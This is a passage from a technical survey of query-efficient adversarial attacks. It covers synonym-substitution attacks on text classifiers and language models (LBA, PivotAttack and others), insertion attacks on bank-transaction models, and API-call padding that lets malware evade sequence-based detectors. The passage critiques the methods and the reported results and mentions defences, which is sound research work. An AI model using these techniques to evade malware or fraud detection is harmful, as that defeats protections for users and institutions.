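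LBA adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated probability distribution. A sampler of this kind takes random steps through the possible texts. It always accepts a step to a more probable text, after correcting for any bias in how it proposes steps, and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one. Write $s$ for the original text, $s^*$ for the current one and $s'$ for the proposed one. LBA repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

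1. Choose a random position among those changed by the starting procedure, and put a random synonym there to make $s'$.
2. Calculate an acceptance rate $\alpha$ from the attacker's own measurements and the replies to earlier queries.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and $\beta$. If it is at least $\alpha$, discard $s'$ without querying the victim.
4. Otherwise, make $s'$ the current text and query the victim.
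5. If the label is wrong, record which positions were changed, restore as many original words as possible, and save the result if it is the best so far.

The acceptance rate is

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(s')\,g(s^* \mid s')}{\pi(s^*)\,g(s' \mid s^*)}\right), \qquad \pi(s') = A(s')\,Q(s', s).$$

The target $\pi$ is meant to be high for texts that are both misclassified and close to the original. $A$ estimates how likely the change is to keep the label wrong. If $j$ is the position just changed, and $f(t)$ counts how often position $t$ was among the changed positions in the misclassified texts found so far, then

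$$A(s') = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}.$$

$Q$ measures text quality. It gives a weight of 0.50 to the drop in the number of changed words from the starting text, 0.25 to semantic similarity, 0.15 to avoiding new grammatical errors, and 0.10 to perplexity under GPT-2 (a measure of how unexpected the wording is). As printed, the perplexity term rises when the text becomes less fluent, so its sign is probably wrong. The factor $g$ should be the probability of proposing each step, but Guo and colleagues calculate it from similarity to the original.

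For example, suppose the proposed text has a quality of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.85, while the current text has 0.66 and 0.88. The quality ratio is 0.91 and the $g$ ratio is about 1.03. If the new position has one more recorded flip than the last one, the ratio of the $A$ values is $e \approx 2.72$. The product of the three ratios is above 1, so LBA accepts the proposal. If the new position has one flip fewer, the product is about 0.34, and with $\beta = 1$ LBA accepts the proposal 34% of the time.

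Step 3 saves the most queries because an attacker can reject thousands of poor texts on a home computer and query the target model only with promising ones. HQA-Attack also calculates similarity without queries, but it uses five queries on random candidates to find each transition word.

### A target that changes during the run

If a Metropolis–Hastings sampler has a fixed target and can reach every text, the share of time it spends on each text is guaranteed to match the target eventually. Guo and colleagues claim that LBA has the same guarantee because its changing target satisfies the necessary condition as the counts accumulate. They give no proof, and the formulas don't support the claim.

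Most samplers that learn as they run keep the target distribution fixed. *An invitation to adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo convergence theory* (2024) describes the original example, which uses past samples to improve its proposals. Many such methods make smaller and smaller adjustments over time. Even then, each step depends on the whole history of the run, which *Stability of adversarial Markov chains, with an application to adaptive MCMC algorithms* (2014) notes makes it extremely difficult to prove that the sampler still converges.

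LBA changes the sampler's target distribution as it runs. *Convergence of adaptive and interacting Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2012) covers samplers in which each setting may have its own long-run distribution, so a changing target doesn't rule out convergence. But how fast the settings may change depends on how fast the sampler settles, and LBA's formula does nothing to slow the changes. Each new flip at a position multiplies that position's weight relative to the others by $e$, no matter how many flips came before. Once one position leads another by ten flips, the ratio of their weights is about 22,000. The sampler would then almost never accept a step from the first position to the second, even though LBA is meant to keep every position open.

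Guo and colleagues also call $f$ a frequency. If $f$ were each position's share of the flips, the adjustments would shrink as flips accumulated. But no position could then have more than 2.72 times the weight of another, so the counts would give much weaker guidance.

The guarantee would fail even if the counts never changed. $A$ depends on which position the last step changed, so the same text can have different target values depending on how the sampler reached it. The factor $g$ doesn't match the proposals either. LBA picks positions and synonyms at random, so with fixed candidate sets a step and its reverse are equally likely, and the correct ratio is 1. Restoring words after each success also moves the sampler in a way the acceptance rule doesn't account for.

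LBA can still be a good attack despite these problems. A guarantee about its long-run behavior would hardly apply to a run of 50 queries, and the attacker needs one good text rather than a representative sample. LBA is best understood as a random search with a useful filter, and it should be judged by its experimental results.

### Fifty to a thousand queries

Guo and colleagues used 500 texts from each of four datasets and set three budgets for each. The table gives results against BERT with the smallest and largest budgets. The last five columns show the share of words changed.

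| Texts | Queries | Success rate of all five | Genetic | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.66% | 30.95% | 21.56% | 23.63% | 25.15% | 14.03% |
| | 150 | 94.61% | 24.14% | 15.76% | 14.66% | 14.42% | 12.05% |
| News stories | 100 | 77.97% | 39.32% | 25.42% | 31.76% | 33.65% | 14.30% |
| | 300 | 87.71% | 28.98% | 17.71% | 15.84% | 14.87% | 12.74% |
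| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.13% | 34.22% | 17.22% | 23.03% | 23.68% | 8.15% |
| | 600 | 99.59% | 20.16% | 11.33% | 12.55% | 12.93% | 6.59% |
| IMDB reviews | 400 | 87.31% | 22.87% | 14.14% | 19.88% | 17.85% | 4.21% |
| | 1,000 | 93.28% | 18.78% | 8.77% | 9.28% | 10.14% | 3.68% |

LBA changes clearly fewer words than the other attacks in every row, and the gap is largest when queries are scarce. With 200 queries, it changes about 12 words of a 152-word Yelp review, while TextHoaxer changes 26. On short texts, the other attacks nearly match LBA as the query limit rises. When the limit goes from 50 to 150 queries, HQA-Attack's share of changed words in film reviews falls by almost 11 percentage points, while LBA's falls by only two.

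The older attacks did much better in earlier tests. Liu and colleagues reported that HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words in IMDB reviews with 1,000 queries against BERT, about the same as LBA's result here and far below the 10.14% in the table. Guo and colleagues used a different copy of BERT and different reviews, and they count the queries for the starting text towards the budget, which may explain some of the gap. LBA's advantage on long texts with 1,000 queries is therefore less certain than it looks from the table. Against a recurrent network on the same dataset, LBA changed 1.85% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 2.17%.

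It is also hard to tell which part of LBA produces the gain. On short film reviews, the full attack changed 14.03% of the words, a version using only the quality score changed 16.57%, and one using only the flip counts changed 19.59%. Guo and colleagues say these tests allowed 100 queries, but the full attack's figures are identical to those for 50 queries in the main experiment. If all three versions had 50 queries, the quality score alone would beat every older attack. If the two partial versions had 100, the quality score alone would do slightly worse than HQA-Attack, which changed 16.23% with that budget.

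In one review that praises a film as "the best espionage picture" in weeks, LBA flips BERT's label by changing "best" to "preferable", while TextHoaxer's version begins "sorta manages to eloped the cuffed". But LBA can also produce nonsense, as when it replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks" in a restaurant review. Human readers and GPT-4o recovered the original class slightly more often from LBA's texts than from those of the other hard-label attacks.

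Besides BERT, Guo and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, a recurrent network and three language models: LLaMA2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b-v1.5 and one they call GPT-4o. They give its version as GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, which looks like the name of a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model they attacked. They tested the language models only with the smallest budgets, on film reviews and Yelp.

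Against a model reported as GPT-4o, every attack succeeded on 71.68% of film reviews with 50 queries. LBA changed 19.78% of the words, and the next best, HQA-Attack, changed 31.77%. On Yelp reviews with 200 queries, every attack succeeded on 50.74%, with LBA changing 22.31% of the words and HQA-Attack 31.35%. Random synonyms flipped this model's label much less often than BERT's, and the successful texts needed far more changes. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna were easier to fool, but both date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

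### Why the success rates are identical

All five hard-label attacks in the table have the same success rate because they use the same starting procedure. A better second stage therefore makes the changes smaller but does not raise the success rate. Ye, Chen and colleagues call this shared rate an upper bound, but it applies only to attacks that begin with this procedure.

The shared rate rises somewhat with the query budget, from 78% to 88% on news stories, because the starting procedure can use more queries to find a misclassified text.

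This procedure is also why hard-label attacks can beat TextFooler when queries are scarce. With 50 queries on short film reviews, TextFooler succeeded against BERT only 13.69% of the time, even though it sees scores. Ranking the words of a 20-word review takes about 20 queries, and the remaining 30 may not cover the candidates for even one word. Random replacement changes a new word with every query, without first ranking the words by importance. With 150 queries, TextFooler succeeded 73.24% of the time. *TextHacker* (2022) found a similar pattern on IMDB, where the genetic hard-label attack and TextHoaxer succeeded far more often than two older population searches when limited to 2,000 queries or fewer.

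These success rates count any flipped label, however much of the text the attack has changed. When *OASIS* allowed 1,000 queries but required a similarity of at least 0.9 and at most 10% of words changed, HQA-Attack succeeded on 32.5% of news stories against DistilBERT, TextHoaxer on 27.3% and LeapAttack on 15.4%. Under limits like these, an attack that starts from a randomly altered text must still bring it close enough to the original, and may run out of queries first. *PivotAttack* (2026) criticises this approach as inefficient and starts from the original text instead.

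## PivotAttack, which works outward from the original text

A hard-label attacker learns almost nothing from changing one word of the original text, but learns more from masking many words at once. If the attacker masks a random half of a review's words, the label changes fairly often, and whether it changes depends on which words remain. After a few dozen such queries, the attacker can estimate which words support the label and replace only those.

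### LimeAttack and TextHacker

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *LimeAttack*, do this with LIME, a standard method for explaining a classifier's decision on a single input. For a text of $n$ words, their attack makes $n$ copies, masks random words in each, and queries the victim with all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the visible words:

$$\hat y_i \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta_j v_{ij}.$$

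Here $\hat y_i$ is the label of copy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy still shows word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The attack uses $\theta_j$ as the importance of word $j$. This surrogate is rough because, for a 20-word text, the attack fits 21 numbers to 20 one-bit replies. A 151-word text would need 151 queries, more than the budget of 100 that Zhu and colleagues allow, so the attack must use fewer copies for a text of that length.

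LimeAttack then replaces words in order of importance and keeps ten altered texts at each step. Without scores, it can't rank them by how close they are to a wrong label, so it keeps about a third from the most similar to the original, a third from the least similar, and a third at random. Against BERT on short film reviews, with up to 1,000 queries, this mixture succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 35.8% when the attack kept only the most similar texts. Choosing words at random instead of by importance lowered the rate to 30.1%.

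*TextHacker* also learns which words matter from the attack's history, but it starts from a heavily altered text, where labels change more often and each reply is more useful. The attack keeps a weight for every candidate word at every position. If it swaps one word for another and the text stays misclassified, the new word gains 0.5 and the old word loses 1, so the position's total falls by 0.5. If the correct label returns, the attack reverses the signs. A low total marks a position where the attack can probably restore the original word.

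On IMDB reviews with 2,000 queries, these weights cut the share of changed words from 6.2% to 3.4%, but raised the success rate only from 79.6% to 81.5%. The history therefore mainly helps repair the text.

### Groups of words that hold the label in place

*PivotAttack*, by Liang, Xiao and colleagues, looks for small groups of words instead of scoring each word separately. The retention precision of a group $S$ is the probability that the label stays the same when the text keeps the words in $S$ and masks the others at random:

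$$p_S = \Pr\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ keeps every word in } S\big].$$

Here $x$ is the original text and $z$ is a masked text. The attack looks for the smallest group with a retention precision of at least 0.85. Liang and colleagues call this group the pivot set.

Finding it is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each group is a machine, or "arm", and each play is a query with a newly masked text that keeps the group's words. The attack works as follows:

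1. Query five randomly masked copies of the text. If the label looks too stable to flip, skip the search for a pivot set.
2. Start with an empty group, and form one candidate group for each word that could join it.
3. Estimate each candidate's retention precision from masked texts, with an upper and a lower confidence bound.
4. Query further for two candidates: the one with the lowest lower bound among those that seem to pass the threshold, and the one with the highest upper bound among those that seem to fail it.
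5. Keep the best candidate. If it doesn't pass the threshold, add another word by returning to step 3 with new candidates.
6. Stop searching after 80 of the 100 queries at the latest, and replace the words in the group. If queries remain, go on to the other words, starting with those whose groups had the highest estimates.

In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the best single word was "great", but its retention precision was below the threshold. Adding "character" raised the precision past the threshold.

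For each word it replaces, the attack considers the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. This choice takes no queries, but because it ignores the victim model, the synonym may support the label as well as the original word did.

A deeper problem is that PivotAttack searches for words that are enough to keep a label in place, which are not always the words an attacker must change to flip it. Suppose the attack masks each word with a probability of one half. One review is classified as "positive" only if both "not" and "bad" are unmasked. Keeping either word gives a retention precision of 50%, and keeping both gives 100%, so the pivot set contains two words, although changing one of them could flip the label. Another review is classified as "negative" if either "terrible" or "awful" is unmasked. Keeping "terrible"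 alone gives a retention precision of 100%, so the pivot set contains one word, but the attacker must change both. PivotAttack can still succeed because "awful" would come next in its order.

### What certainty costs

The confidence bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true probability $q$ would explain an observed share $p$:

$$d(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

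After $N$ queries, the lower bound is the smallest $q$ below $p$ for which $d(p,q)$ is at most $\beta/N$. For a single group and an allowed error probability of $\delta$, $\beta$ is $-\ln\delta$.

Suppose the label stays the same in nine of ten masked texts, and the attacker wants 90% confidence. Then $\beta/N$ is 2.303/10, or 0.230. Since $d(0.9, 0.60)$ is 0.226, the lower bound is just under 0.60. The attacker can therefore conclude only that the label survives masking at least about 60% of the time. Raising the bound to 0.85 would take about 212 queries if the label kept surviving nine times in ten, but only 15 if it never changed.

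Comparing groups costs even more, because one of many groups may look good by luck. For $K$ groups in round $t$, the attack uses

$$\beta(K,t) = \ln\frac{\lambda K t^{\alpha}}{\delta} + \ln\ln\frac{\lambda K t^{\alpha}}{\delta},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With 20 groups in the first round and $\lambda = 1$, $\beta$ rises from 2.3 to about 7.0, and the same nine in ten guarantee a retention precision of only 0.34.

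An attacker with 100 queries can't do this, and PivotAttack was tested with much looser settings. It guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen group's retention precision is within $\epsilon$ of the best group's. Liang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.85 and $\epsilon$ to 0.9, so the chosen group is guaranteed only a 15% or greater chance of being within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best group had a retention precision of 0.95, a group with 0.05 would be close enough. The bounds can still direct queries usefully, but they guarantee almost nothing about the result.

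Long texts are also a problem, because five masked texts for each of 133 one-word groups would take 665 queries. The attack could avoid most of these queries by reusing masked texts, since a text that shows half the words provides a sample for each of those words. Even then, it would probably use most of its 80 queries on single words, and its estimates would be average effects much like LimeAttack's weights.

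### The test with 100 queries

Liang and colleagues gave each attack 100 queries per text. The table shows the success rate and the share of words changed against BERT.

| Texts | PivotAttack | HyGloadAttack | LimeAttack | VIWHard | TextHacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9.7%, 1.0% | 9.7%, 2.1% | 7.2%, 2.6% | 8.2%, 1.2% | 7.4%, 2.5% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7%, 1.9% | 36.0%, 3.4% | 36.6%, 3.0% | 39.0%, 2.0% | 34.6%, 3.9% |
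| Short film reviews | 47.5%, 5.9% | 41.3%, 5.7% | 40.1%, 5.8% | 36.3%, 5.5% | 38.5%, 6.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5%, 2.2% | 16.3%, 3.3% | 13.4%, 2.5% | 11.4%, 1.9% | 14.8%, 3.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 30.6%, 6.4% | 25.0%, 6.7% | 27.2%, 6.1% | 26.1%, 6.8% | 19.2%, 6.9% |

VIWHard ranks words with a model trained on the attacker's own computer, so the ranking takes no queries. *HyGloadAttack* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) searches the space of word vectors from a random starting text, and also exchanges words to avoid getting stuck.

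HyGloadAttack ties with PivotAttack on Yelp while changing twice as many words, and does slightly better on Amazon reviews. With 1,000 texts, a success rate near 10% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the small gaps on these long reviews could be due to chance. PivotAttack's lead on the short film reviews is much clearer.

The bandit search explains only part of PivotAttack's performance. Against a recurrent network, replacing the pivot set with random words cut the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews. Even with random words, PivotAttack did better on Yelp than LimeAttack's 11.9%.

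PivotAttack's limit on changed words also affects its lead. The limit is

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\; h_{\text{base}} + \frac{B_{\text{rm}}}{L}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{rm}}$ is the number of queries left, $L$ is the length of the text, and $h_{\text{base}}$ is 10%. With 20 queries left and 18 words, the fraction is above 1, so only $h_{\max}$ matters, and Liang and colleagues don't report its value. When they fixed the limit at 10%, PivotAttack's success rate against the recurrent network fell to 14.4% on Yelp and 47.2% on short film reviews. TextHacker had 14.5% on Yelp, and LimeAttack had 48.3% on the film reviews. If those attacks had a fixed 10% limit, PivotAttack's lead over them came from being allowed more changes.

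Liang and colleagues credit much of PivotAttack's success to how it handles combinations of words. But it kept most of that success on film reviews under a 10% limit on changed words, which allows only one change in a typical 18-word review.

### Victims that were often wrong to begin with

Liang and colleagues also attacked two versions of Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The zero-shot version receives just an instruction to classify the text. The fine-tuned version was trained further on the task.

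| Texts | Zero-shot accuracy | PivotAttack's success | Fine-tuned accuracy | PivotAttack's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 23.7% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 46.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.0% | 16.1% | 98.3% | 3.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 88.5% | 21.8% | 97.1% | 6.5% |
| Short film reviews | 79.7% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 32.1% |
| Film-review sentences | 85.3% | 52.6% | 95.8% | 29.6% |

The 93.5% success rate on Yahoo is mostly due to the victim model being weak. Before any attack, the zero-shot model chose the correct topic out of ten for fewer than a quarter of the questions, and every attack in the comparison had a success rate of at least 82.7%.

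These success rates probably include texts that the victim had already misclassified. LimeAttack's formula counts every wrong label as a success and divides by all inputs. The figures in *PivotAttack* are consistent with this method, because every attack's success rate is higher than the victim's original error rate for all victims and classification datasets. *OASIS*, from the same research group, counts only texts that the victim classified correctly. In its tests against zero-shot Qwen2.5, TextHacker succeeded on 14.2% of Yahoo questions with 1,000 queries, compared with 93.1% with 100 queries in PivotAttack's test. OASIS also required high semantic similarity, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

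If the reported rates include errors the model made before the attack, removing those errors gives an estimate of the usual success rate. On Yahoo, subtracting the original 76.3% error rate from 93.5% leaves 17.2 percentage points, or 73% of the questions the zero-shot model had answered correctly. The same calculation gives 16% for the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning still makes a large difference. Against BERT, PivotAttack's rates would be about 6% on Yelp, 24% on Yahoo and 38% on short film reviews.

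### Ten per cent or ninety-seven

PivotAttack's 9.7% on Yelp against BERT looks very poor beside the 97.13% that Guo and colleagues report for LBA and its rivals on the same dataset. But the two figures measure different things. TextHoaxer appears in both tests and in two others, and its success rate on Yelp varies just as widely:

| Test | Victim | Queries | Limit on changed words | TextHoaxer's success |
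|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PivotAttack* | BERT | 100 | 10%, possibly more | 5.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | 200 | None stated | 97.1% |
| *OASIS* | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 10%, with similarity of at least 0.9 | 63.8% |
| *TextHacker* | BERT | 2,000 | 25% | 58.3% |

A success rate therefore means little without the query budget and the limit on changes. The size of the candidate sets also matters. The *TextHacker* test allowed only four synonyms per word and *OASIS* allowed 50, which probably explains why TextHoaxer did slightly worse with 2,000 queries and a looser limit than with 1,000.

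The limit on changes and the starting procedure account for much of the gap between 10% and 97%. Guo and colleagues count any text that flips the label as a success, even the random starting text, and with 200 queries on Yelp the attacks changed between 8% and 34% of the words on average. Under a 10% limit, an attack on a 133-word review may change only 13 words. A random start may change 40 words, and finding that start and then restoring words can take up to 120 queries, so a budget of 100 may run out before the text is close enough to the original.

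More queries remove much of this obstacle. Against DistilBERT on Yelp, with 100 queries, TextHoaxer succeeded 7.0% of the time, LeapAttack 7.6% and LimeAttack 8.0%. With 1,000 queries in *OASIS*, TextHoaxer reached 63.8% and LeapAttack 52.0%, but LimeAttack reached only 19.0% and VIWHard 12.5%. Working outward from the original helped LimeAttack only when queries were very scarce. *OASIS* didn't include PivotAttack. Liang and colleagues compare PivotAttack with other attacks at larger budgets, up to 500 queries, but only on short texts, where it stayed ahead.

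The victim models also differ, even when they have the same name. Zhu et al. and Liang et al. both attacked BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries and a limit of about 10%. LimeAttack succeeded 29.2% of the time in the first test and 40.1% in the second, while TextHoaxer succeeded 27.0% and 37.0% of the time. The use of separately trained copies of BERT probably accounts for much of this roughly ten-point difference.

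Neither PivotAttack's test nor LBA's includes the other attack, but the published averages allow a rough comparison. With 200 queries on Yelp, LBA changed an average of 8.15% of the words in the texts where it succeeded. At least 18.5% of those texts must have had less than 10% of their words changed, because if more than 81.5% had reached 10%, the average would have been higher. LBA's success rate under PivotAttack's basic limit is therefore at least 18%, and probably much higher. This shows that an attack can start from a heavily altered text and, with only 200 queries, still bring the changes in many long reviews below a strict limit. It doesn't show which attack is better, because PivotAttack had half as many queries and a different copy of BERT.

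## Attacks on bank transactions, program calls and other event sequences

A customer's bank history is a sequence of separate items, like a text, but transactions have no synonyms. If an attacker replaces a purchase at a chemist with a cash withdrawal, the history shows the customer doing something different. The customer also can't change past purchases, although anyone with the card can make new ones. Adding events is therefore often easier than replacing them, while in text replacement is usually easier.

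Events have no synonyms to narrow the set of candidates, so an attacker has to consider every type of event. If a bank uses 187 codes for purchase types, each purchase added to a history can have any of them. Adding two purchases at the end allows 187² = 34,969 combinations, and adding four allows more than a billion.

The order and timing of events also matter. A program can't read from a file it has already closed, and two payments a minute apart may look more suspicious than the same payments a week apart. Finally, someone may have to carry out each event, which can cost money or slow a program down.

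### Adding purchases to a card history

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked neural networks that read card transactions, each with a merchant-type code, an amount and a time. The data came from three financial institutions and covered four tasks. Two were to predict which of four age groups a customer belonged to, and the others were to predict who would leave the bank and who would fail to repay a loan. The average number of transactions in a history ranged from 43 to 268, depending on the task.

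In the black-box tests, the attacker never queried the victim. Fursov and colleagues trained the victim on 65% of the data and a surrogate on the other 35%. The attacker searched for changes that fooled the surrogate, and these worked on the victim only if the two models made similar mistakes. This method requires labelled histories from the same source, covering about 1,750 customers even in the smallest dataset, and an outsider would struggle to get such records.

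The attacker chose transactions in two main ways. Sampling Fool uses a masked language model trained on transaction histories to propose about a hundred altered versions, and keeps the one that fools the surrogate most. The other method adapts the fast gradient sign method, an image attack. It shifts the vector that represents a transaction in the direction that raises the surrogate's error, then picks the real transaction type with the nearest vector. Both methods can replace past transactions or add new ones at the end.

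Fursov and colleagues describe their main measure, "adversarial accuracy", as the share of customers the victim still classifies correctly. But their formula counts predictions that stayed the same, and most of their other figures fit the formula. The table therefore shows the share of predictions that changed when the gradient method added transactions at the end. This share includes customers whom the victim had already misclassified, so it is not an attack success rate. On the first age task, the victim in the first column of results classified only 56% of customers correctly before any attack.

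| Task | Transactions added | Surrogate of the same type | Surrogate of a different type | Full access to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 4 | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| Age group, second dataset | 4 | 81% | 20% | 95% |
| Leaving the bank | 4 | 54% | 57% | 65% |
| Loan default | 6 | 56% | 36% | 86% |

The surrogate of a different type was a convolutional network, and the victim in that column was also a slightly different recurrent network. With these changes, the share fell from 81% to 20% on the second age dataset. An attacker who never queries the victim can't tell which of these cases applies, but a single query would show whether a particular altered history had worked.

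The results also don't support the general claim that changing at most two transactions fools a model at least 80% of the time. One black-box attack reached that rate on the second age dataset, where adding two transactions changed 88% of predictions. On the first age dataset and the task of predicting which customers would leave, adding two transactions changed between 38% and 55% of predictions.

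Amounts mattered less than merchant codes. On the first age dataset, one added transaction changed 91% of predictions when its amount was limited to 300 (in an unnamed currency), 80% with a limit of 1,000, and 99% with a limit of 10,000. Fursov and colleagues conclude that the limit makes no difference. The three lowest limits did slightly worse than the four highest, but a cheap purchase was usually enough to change the prediction. In the black-box comparison, four added transactions changed only 53% of predictions, so the attacker in this test probably had access to the victim model's gradients.

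Fursov and colleagues tested two defences. The first added altered histories with the correct labels to the victim's training data. On the second age dataset, adding about 15,000 of them made the victim robust to most of the attacks, although Sampling Fool still worked to some extent. The second defence used a separate network to tell altered histories from real ones. With equal numbers of each, the network was 97% to 100% accurate when the attacks had added transactions at the end, but only 42% to 66% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, when Sampling Fool had replaced past transactions.

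The attacks that a customer could carry out were therefore the easiest to detect. The gradient method is easy to spot because it keeps adding the same few merchant codes, many of which the customer has never used. A bank without examples of an attack might detect it less reliably, since the detector was apparently trained on the attacks it was later tested on.

### Ten changes in 300 transactions

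*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) tested similar attacks in a competition. The attacked models predicted loan defaults from 300 transactions per customer. Attackers could change at most ten of these transactions, and each amount had to stay within the usual range for that type of merchant.

The competition scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random customer who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. With full access to a recurrent network, the attackers cut its score from about 0.69 to 0.25, so it usually gave the defaulter the lower risk. Against models that other participants had built and kept hidden, the average drop was only about 0.05.

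In a later comparison, an attack guided by the recurrent network's own scores cut the network's AUC from 0.70 to 0.40, but the same attack guided by boosted decision trees left it at 0.69. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence.

That conclusion applies to attackers who can't query the victim as they search. The participants submitted finished histories in two rounds. One of the attacks in the later comparison tried 1,000 possible changes at each of ten steps, or 10,000 per customer, and scored them with a model the attacker already had. The competition doesn't show how well secrecy would protect the victim from an attacker who could query it a few hundred times, although a bank has little reason to answer hundreds of queries about hypothetical histories.

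The best defended model combined boosted trees with a filter that removed suspicious transactions. Its AUC was 0.75 without an attack and never fell below 0.71. The trees used totals and averages for each type of merchant and ignored the order of transactions, so order probably matters little for predicting defaults.

Some newer payment models are large transformers. *TREASURE* (2025), which presents a model from Visa, reports that transformers handle transaction sequences better than the type of recurrent network used in the competition. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a transformer trained on billions of records from a large payment network. The 2021 attack is still used to test robustness, for example in *Looking around you* (2025), but its success against small recurrent networks is weak evidence of how well it would work against models of this size.

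Fraud detection is a harder target for a query attack because a query may be a real attempt to pay, and a flagged query may get the card blocked. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which trains an attack on card-fraud detectors by trial and error, found only a handful of earlier studies in this area. (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, study a different threat, in which the attacker alters the training data.)

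### Programs that must still work

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that queries the classifiers it targets. These classify a running program by its calls to the operating system. They process the calls in windows of 140 and label the program malicious if they classify any window as malicious. The attacker knows that the classifier takes calls as input, but not how it works, and sees either a label or a score.

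The altered program must still do everything it did before. Removing or replacing a call could break it, so the attack only adds calls that don't affect what the program does. It adds at most 70 in each window of 140 calls, because too many would slow the program and make it look unusual. Each addition also pushes later calls towards the next window, so changes to one window affect the next.

The attack reduces queries in two ways. First, instead of random calls, it adds calls that a generative model has produced to resemble those of harmless programs. Second, it makes all 70 additions at once, then repeatedly removes half of those remaining as long as the window still evades detection. Halving takes about six or seven steps, while adding calls one at a time can take 70. Some hard-label attacks on text similarly start from a heavily altered version and work back toward the original.

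The table shows the share of initially correctly detected programs that evaded a recurrent network when the attacker saw only labels and could make 200 queries.

| Calls added | One at a time | All at once, then halved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.25% | 42.25% |
| Resembling harmless programs | 44.24% | 87.96% |

Each method alone roughly doubles the success rate, and together they quadruple it. With scores, the best version of the attack succeeded 97.53% of the time. Scores helped much less with 100 queries, when the success rates were 84.77% with scores and 82.21% with labels alone.

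The label-only attack used 142.9 queries on average. A recording of average length (10,000 calls) has about 71 windows, so the attack used about two queries per window. Most windows must therefore pass with few or no changes.

An earlier surrogate attack from the same group used 2,258.4 queries and succeeded against 99.99% of programs. It added about two calls for every 10,000 in the original program (0.017%), while the newer attack added about 2,200 (22%). The newer attack uses fewer queries but makes the program much slower. An attacker with 16 or more programs to disguise could use fewer queries per program with the earlier attack, by training one surrogate and reusing it. However, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that an attacker usually has only one program to disguise, and that a service may block anyone who sends thousands of queries in a short time.

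The label-only attack succeeded about 90% of the time against several neural networks, but only 59% to 60% against logistic regression, a support vector machine and boosted trees. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the effect of each call in a recurrent network depends on its context, which the added calls change, while many calls have little weight in a linear model. They trained all the victim models themselves because they could not get a commercial classifier of this kind to test.

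Adding a second input to the classifier made the attack less successful only when the attacker did not change that input. Changing only the program calls succeeded 89.67% of the time against a classifier that used calls alone, but 23.76% of the time against one that also used the text strings stored in the program file. Changing both the calls and the strings raised the success rate against the second classifier to 90.06%.

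In *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) object that earlier insertion attacks could produce impossible call orders, such as reading a file after closing it. Their attack inserts call patterns common in harmless programs and keeps the calls in each pattern in order. The attack tests these additions on a surrogate model trained on the target classifier's outputs. They also reject attacks that edit the recorded log directly, because anyone who can do that already has a high level of control over the computer.

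One defence against insertion attacks is to ignore anything that could be padding. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) describes a classifier that uses only the critical parts of a program's behaviour. In the paper's tests, this filtered out inserted fragments, and the classifier withstood the attacks better than the older models it was compared with.

### Moving events in time

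An attacker can also change when events happen without changing the events themselves. *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that predict the type and time of the next event. A marked temporal point process is a statistical model of events in continuous time, where each event has a type, or "mark".

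The size of a time shift is a poor guide to how much it changes a sequence. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the distance between the original sequence $H$ and the altered one $H'$ roughly as

$$\mathrm{Dist}(H,H') = \sum_i \Big( \big|(t'_i - t'_1) - (t_i - t_1)\big| + \rho_c\,\mathbf{1}[c'_i \ne c_i] \Big).$$

Here $t_i$ and $c_i$ are the time and type of the event in position $i$, and $\rho_c$ is the weight of a change in type. For example, suppose events A, B, C and D happen at times 1, 2, 2.1 and 4. Delaying all four by 5 gives a distance of zero because the gaps between them stay the same. Delaying only B by 0.2 moves it behind C. The second and third positions then each have a different event type and a time 0.1 later than before, so the distance is $0.2 + 2\rho_c$.

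The attack, PERMTPP, therefore chooses a new order first and then finds small time shifts that produce it. A sequence of 51 events, the average length in one dataset, has about $10^{66}$ possible orders, so the attacker trains a neural network to propose good ones. Training uses a smooth approximation of reordering so that it can follow gradients.

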